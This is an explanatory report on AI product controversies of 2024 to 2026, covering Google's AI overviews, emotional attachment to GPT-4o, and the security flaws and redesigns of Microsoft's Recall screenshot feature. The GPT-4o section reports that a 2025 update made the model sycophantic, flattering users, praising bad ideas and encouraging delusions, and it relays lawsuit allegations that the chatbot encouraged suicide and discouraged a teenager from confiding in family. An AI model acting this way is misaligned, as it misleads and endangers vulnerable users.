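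Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The second point is fair, since the questions are deliberately obscure. The test is better evidence that overviews have improved than of how often ordinary searches go wrong. But at Google's scale, even an error rate well below 9% would mean a very large number of wrong answers, and most would be less obvious than the suggestion to put glue on pizza.

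### Attachment to chatbots

An assistant that laughs and sounds pleased to hear from its user also raised the worry that people would grow attached to it or let it influence them too easily. Before the launch, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other categories it tracked. In August 2024, it warned that a humanlike voice might encourage emotional reliance, after hearing some early testers talk to the model as if they had formed a bond with it.

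People did become attached to GPT-4o, but the worst problems arose mostly in typed conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model, then withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when they were wrong. The updated model praised plainly bad ideas and encouraged people's delusions. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, so the signal weakened the training that had kept flattery in check.

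At least nine US lawsuits make the graver allegation that GPT-4o encouraged users to end their lives. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, brought the best-known case that August. Their complaint relies on months of written exchanges in which, they say, ChatGPT became his closest confidant and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Courts have not yet determined what caused these deaths, but the complaints describe a chatbot that had a long memory, was always available and tended to agree with users, all of which is possible in text.

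Users' grief at losing the model also had little to do with its spoken voice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for subscribers after complaints that the new model was cold. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, although developers could still use it in their own software. Some users had considered themselves in a relationship with it. Protesters using the slogan #Keep4o mostly praised its warmth and writing, and one plea called it "the only model that still feels human".

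Some users were attached to ChatGPT's voices too, though not always to the new one. When OpenAI planned to drop the older voice mode in 2025, enough users objected that it changed its mind. They preferred the older mode's chain of separate models, which GPT-4o was supposed to improve on.

In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI compared speech with text by assigning 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by typing, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one. At first the voices seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but this advantage shrank among those who used it most. Heavy users were lonelier and more dependent whichever version they had. The researchers did not control how long people used ChatGPT, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The experiment gives little support to the idea that an expressive voice was the main danger.

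## Microsoft Recall and the privacy alarm

### What Microsoft announced

On May 20, 2024, hours before Johansson's statement about Sky, Microsoft presented Recall at its campus in Redmond, Washington. The feature would run only on Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers with a chip that could perform 40 trillion AI operations a second. Microsoft also said GPT-4o would soon be available in its Copilot assistant.

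Recall was supposed to help people who remembered seeing something on their computer but not where. The launch transcript, Nadella and Mehdi's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (2024), includes a demonstration by Carolina Hernandez, whose team developed the feature. Hernandez searched for "blue pantsuit with sequined lace for Abuelita", and Recall found a family chat on Discord from about three weeks earlier. Hernandez also found a presentation by describing a purple chart in it.

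Recall took a screenshot every few seconds. Software on the PC read the text in each image and saved it in a database. AI models also converted the text and images into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to things with related meanings. This let Recall connect the word "peacock" with the colour blue, for example.

All of this happened on the user's own machine. Yusuf Mehdi, the executive who introduced the feature, promised to keep the index "private and local and secure" and not to train AI models on it. According to Microsoft's written announcement, *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*, users could also delete screenshots, pause Recall or exclude particular apps and websites. These promises addressed the fear that Microsoft would look at people's data, but someone else might still get into the PC.

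### The first objections

By May 22, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was asking Microsoft what safeguards protected Recall users, according to Silicon Republic's *UK watchdog probes Microsoft over its Copilot+ ‘Recall’ feature* (2024). The regulator said companies must "rigorously assess and mitigate risks to peoples' rights and freedoms" before releasing a product. Its questions did not amount to a finding that Microsoft had broken the law.

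Microsoft said that a hacker would need to get hold of the device, unlock it and sign in to see the screenshots, according to the BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots*. But it said that Recall would not remove passwords or financial account details from the screenshots. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, thought people might avoid some websites and documents because they knew the computer was recording. Jen Caltrider, who led a privacy team at Mozilla, said that a court could order a user to hand over the history, and that Microsoft could later change its policy of keeping it on the device. The lawyer Daniel Tozer asked how people who appeared on a user's screen during a video call would give their consent.

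### Why local storage was not enough

Suppose Ana sends Ben a message about a medical diagnosis, using an app that deletes messages after a day. Ben reads it on a PC running the original version of Recall. While the message is on the screen, Recall takes a screenshot, reads the words and saves them. The next day the app deletes the message for both of them, but Recall still has a copy.

A week later, Ben installs a free game that contains an infostealer, a common type of malware that collects passwords and other valuable data for criminals. It runs under Ben's account, so it can open any file Ben can. Disk encryption would protect those files if someone stole the laptop while it was switched off, but the PC decrypts them for Ben's programs once Ben has signed in. The infostealer sends Recall's database, including Ana's diagnosis, to the criminals, even though Microsoft has kept its promise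 not to look at the message.

Someone with access to the machine wouldn't need malware. If Ben's partner knows the password, the partner can sign in and search for Ana's name. Ana never agreed to this and has no way of knowing whether Ben uses Recall.

Even without Recall, an infostealer on Ben's PC could take his saved passwords and documents and start taking its own screenshots. But it could not recover a message that had disappeared before the malware was installed.

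### What Beaumont and Hagenah found

Before Recall's release, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, got it working on a PC without the special chip. In *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, he reported that the database stored the text from the screenshots unencrypted whenever the user was signed in, including messages that people or their apps had since deleted. Recall left out private windows in Microsoft's Edge browser, but not in Google Chrome. He also said that a second user account on the same PC could open the database, although Microsoft had said that only its owner could.

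The text Recall saved over several days took up only about 90 kilobytes, so an attacker could upload months of it in seconds. Beaumont tested this with an ordinary infostealer on a PC protected by Microsoft's security software for businesses. The software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the infostealer had taken the Recall data. The programmer Simon Willison stressed in a June 1 post (Willison (2024)) that malware could now target a single file containing a huge amount of valuable information.

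One researcher's test on one machine was enough to disprove Microsoft's statement that a hacker would need the device itself, but it can't show how often real attacks would succeed. Beaumont also warned that employees who looked at customer records would leave copies in Recall, which criminals could steal without breaking into the company's systems. Beaumont objected to Microsoft calling Recall optional, because it was on unless the buyer turned it off during setup.

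Beaumont withheld the technical details to give Microsoft time to fix the problems, but Alexander Hagenah, an executive at the Swiss stock exchange operator SIX, published a working tool called TotalRecall. Help Net Security's *TotalRecall shows how easily data collected by Windows Recall can be stolen* (2024) described the tool on June 5.

Wired also covered the tool, but after the events of May. According to the news site RubicOnline, Wired reported that TotalRecall could "pull all the information" from Recall automatically. Rigby's *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows' New Recall*, a summary of Wired's story for a security research digest, adds that researchers had been comparing Recall to spyware and to stalkerware, which people use to monitor a partner secretly.

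Publishing the tool made the flaw easier for other researchers to check and potentially easier for criminals to exploit. The immediate danger was small because the first Copilot+ PCs would not go on sale until June 18.

### Delay and redesign

On June 7, Microsoft said Recall would be off unless users turned it on. They would also have to set up Windows Hello, which signs people in with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and confirm they were present before searching. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) added, "we encrypted the search index database", which fits Beaumont's finding that the text had been readable.

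Six days later the company postponed the release. Recall would go first to members of the Windows Insider Program, who test unfinished versions of Windows, rather than to everyone who bought a Copilot+ PC. Microsoft normally tests features this way. Directions on Microsoft (2024) said that Recall had received little or no outside testing because the company wanted a surprise for launch day. If so, secrecy probably explains how such obvious flaws got so close to release.

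Microsoft published a much more thorough redesign on September 27. Recall would now encrypt its stored data and process it in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of Windows cannot read, even with administrator permissions. A security chip in the PC would protect the encryption keys, and the enclave would use them only after the user signed in with Windows Hello. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) says that an unnamed outside security company also tested the design.

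In Ben's case, an infostealer that copied the new database would get only scrambled data. When Ben searched Recall, the enclave would briefly decrypt the data it needed and send back the results. After a while, Ben would have to sign in again. A new filter, on by default, would try to keep out passwords, credit card numbers and national ID numbers, but Ana's message contains none of these. Recall still accepted a PIN if the fingerprint reader or camera failed, so a partner who knew Ben's PIN might get in.

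The redesign let people remove Recall completely. Earlier that month, some users had noticed an option to uninstall it, and Microsoft had told them the option was a bug.

Insiders received the new version in November 2024, according to the blogger Voss, and Microsoft released it to Copilot+ PC owners in April 2025. That month, the University of Pennsylvania's security office still warned that Recall posed "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges" and strongly urged the university's Windows administrators to disable it, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026).

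### Signal, Brave and AdGuard

Encryption protects what Recall has already saved, but some software makers did not want Recall to save their users' activity at all. In May 2025, the private messaging app Signal added a setting that hides its window from Recall and other screenshot tools, and turned it on by default in Windows 11. The setting relies on technology that film companies use to stop people copying videos. Signal's developers complained that Microsoft had given them no proper way to exclude a messaging app, and that their workaround could interfere with accessibility tools. The Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard added their own blocks that July.

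Signal's block would have kept Ana's message out of Recall as long as Ben left the block on, so she would still have had to trust his settings. A reader commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025) suggested that Signal should also tell people when someone else in a chat was using Recall.

### The dispute over the redesign

In March 2026, Hagenah told Microsoft that malware could still get at Recall's data, and released a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, to demonstrate it. He did not break the encryption, and he called the enclave "rock solid". His objection was that, to show Ben an old screenshot, Recall has to decrypt it and pass it to a display program that runs outside the enclave with much weaker protection. Malware already running under Ben's account can wait for Ben to sign in to Recall and then collect the decrypted data.

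Hagenah wrote that "the vault door is titanium" but "the wall next to it is drywall." PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes him saying more plainly that "the trust boundary ends too early".

Microsoft closed the case on April 3. It told Hagenah that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president for security, thanked him for the report but said the tool did not bypass "a security boundary".

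Microsoft had documented this part of the design in a September 2024 post, which said that the display program ran outside the enclave and was treated as untrusted. Any screenshot has to leave the enclave before a person can look at it, and a program on a PC can usually do most of what the person running it can do. Some people had made a similar argument in response to Beaumont in 2024, that once a hacker can run code on a PC, it is "already game over". Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks* called the matter a grey area.

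But Microsoft said in the same post that the time limit on each sign-in "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with the user. Hagenah says riding along is exactly what his tool does. Microsoft's wording is defensible because "restricts" is weaker than "prevents", but many readers would have taken it as a stronger assurance.

Hagenah also reported that he could extract screenshots and read some of the information stored with them without using Windows Hello. That finding is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's 2024 statement that snapshots "are available only after you authenticate".

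The redesign made Recall safer. In the version Beaumont tested, malware or another account on the PC could copy the whole text database at any time. The main attack that Hagenah demonstrated in 2026 works only after the user opens Recall. This requirement gives good protection to people who rarely use the feature, but it helps regular users less because malware can wait for them to open it.

GeekWire reported in April 2026 that criminals had already written code to steal Recall's screenshots, but it named no victims or specific malware. The published demonstrations are good evidence that such theft is possible, but they don't show that it is common.

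### Recall in late 2026

Recall is still optional, and GeekWire reported in April 2026 that under 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it. In January, the news site Windows Central had reported that Microsoft was rethinking both Recall and its wider push to put AI into Windows.

In October 2026, Windows Latest reported that Microsoft was testing a new app codenamed Project Pantheon. Frischholz's *Ohne Datenschutz-Desaster?: Microsoft arbeitet an Neuauflage der Recall-App*, for the German site ComputerBase, relayed the story and described the app as a new version of the Recall idea. The main difference is that people choose what to save. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) says that the app does not record the screen automatically. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reports that users search what they have saved by chatting with the app,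 and that it runs in the cloud and has no launch date.

Under this design, Ana's message would disappear on schedule unless Ben deliberately saved it, and malware would have a much smaller archive to steal. But a cloud service would break Microsoft's May 2024 promise to keep everything on the user's device. Caltrider's worry about court orders would become more pressing, because the authorities could seek the data from Microsoft instead of from the user.

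It is unclear whether Pantheon would replace Recall. A November 2026 article on the German investor site FinanzNachrichten, also called *Windows 11* (2026), said Microsoft apparently planned to change Recall and then offer it more widely. This source is weak and may be a confused account of the Pantheon reports. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*, which calls the new feature Context Vault, found that some people disliked the idea even without the automatic screenshots.
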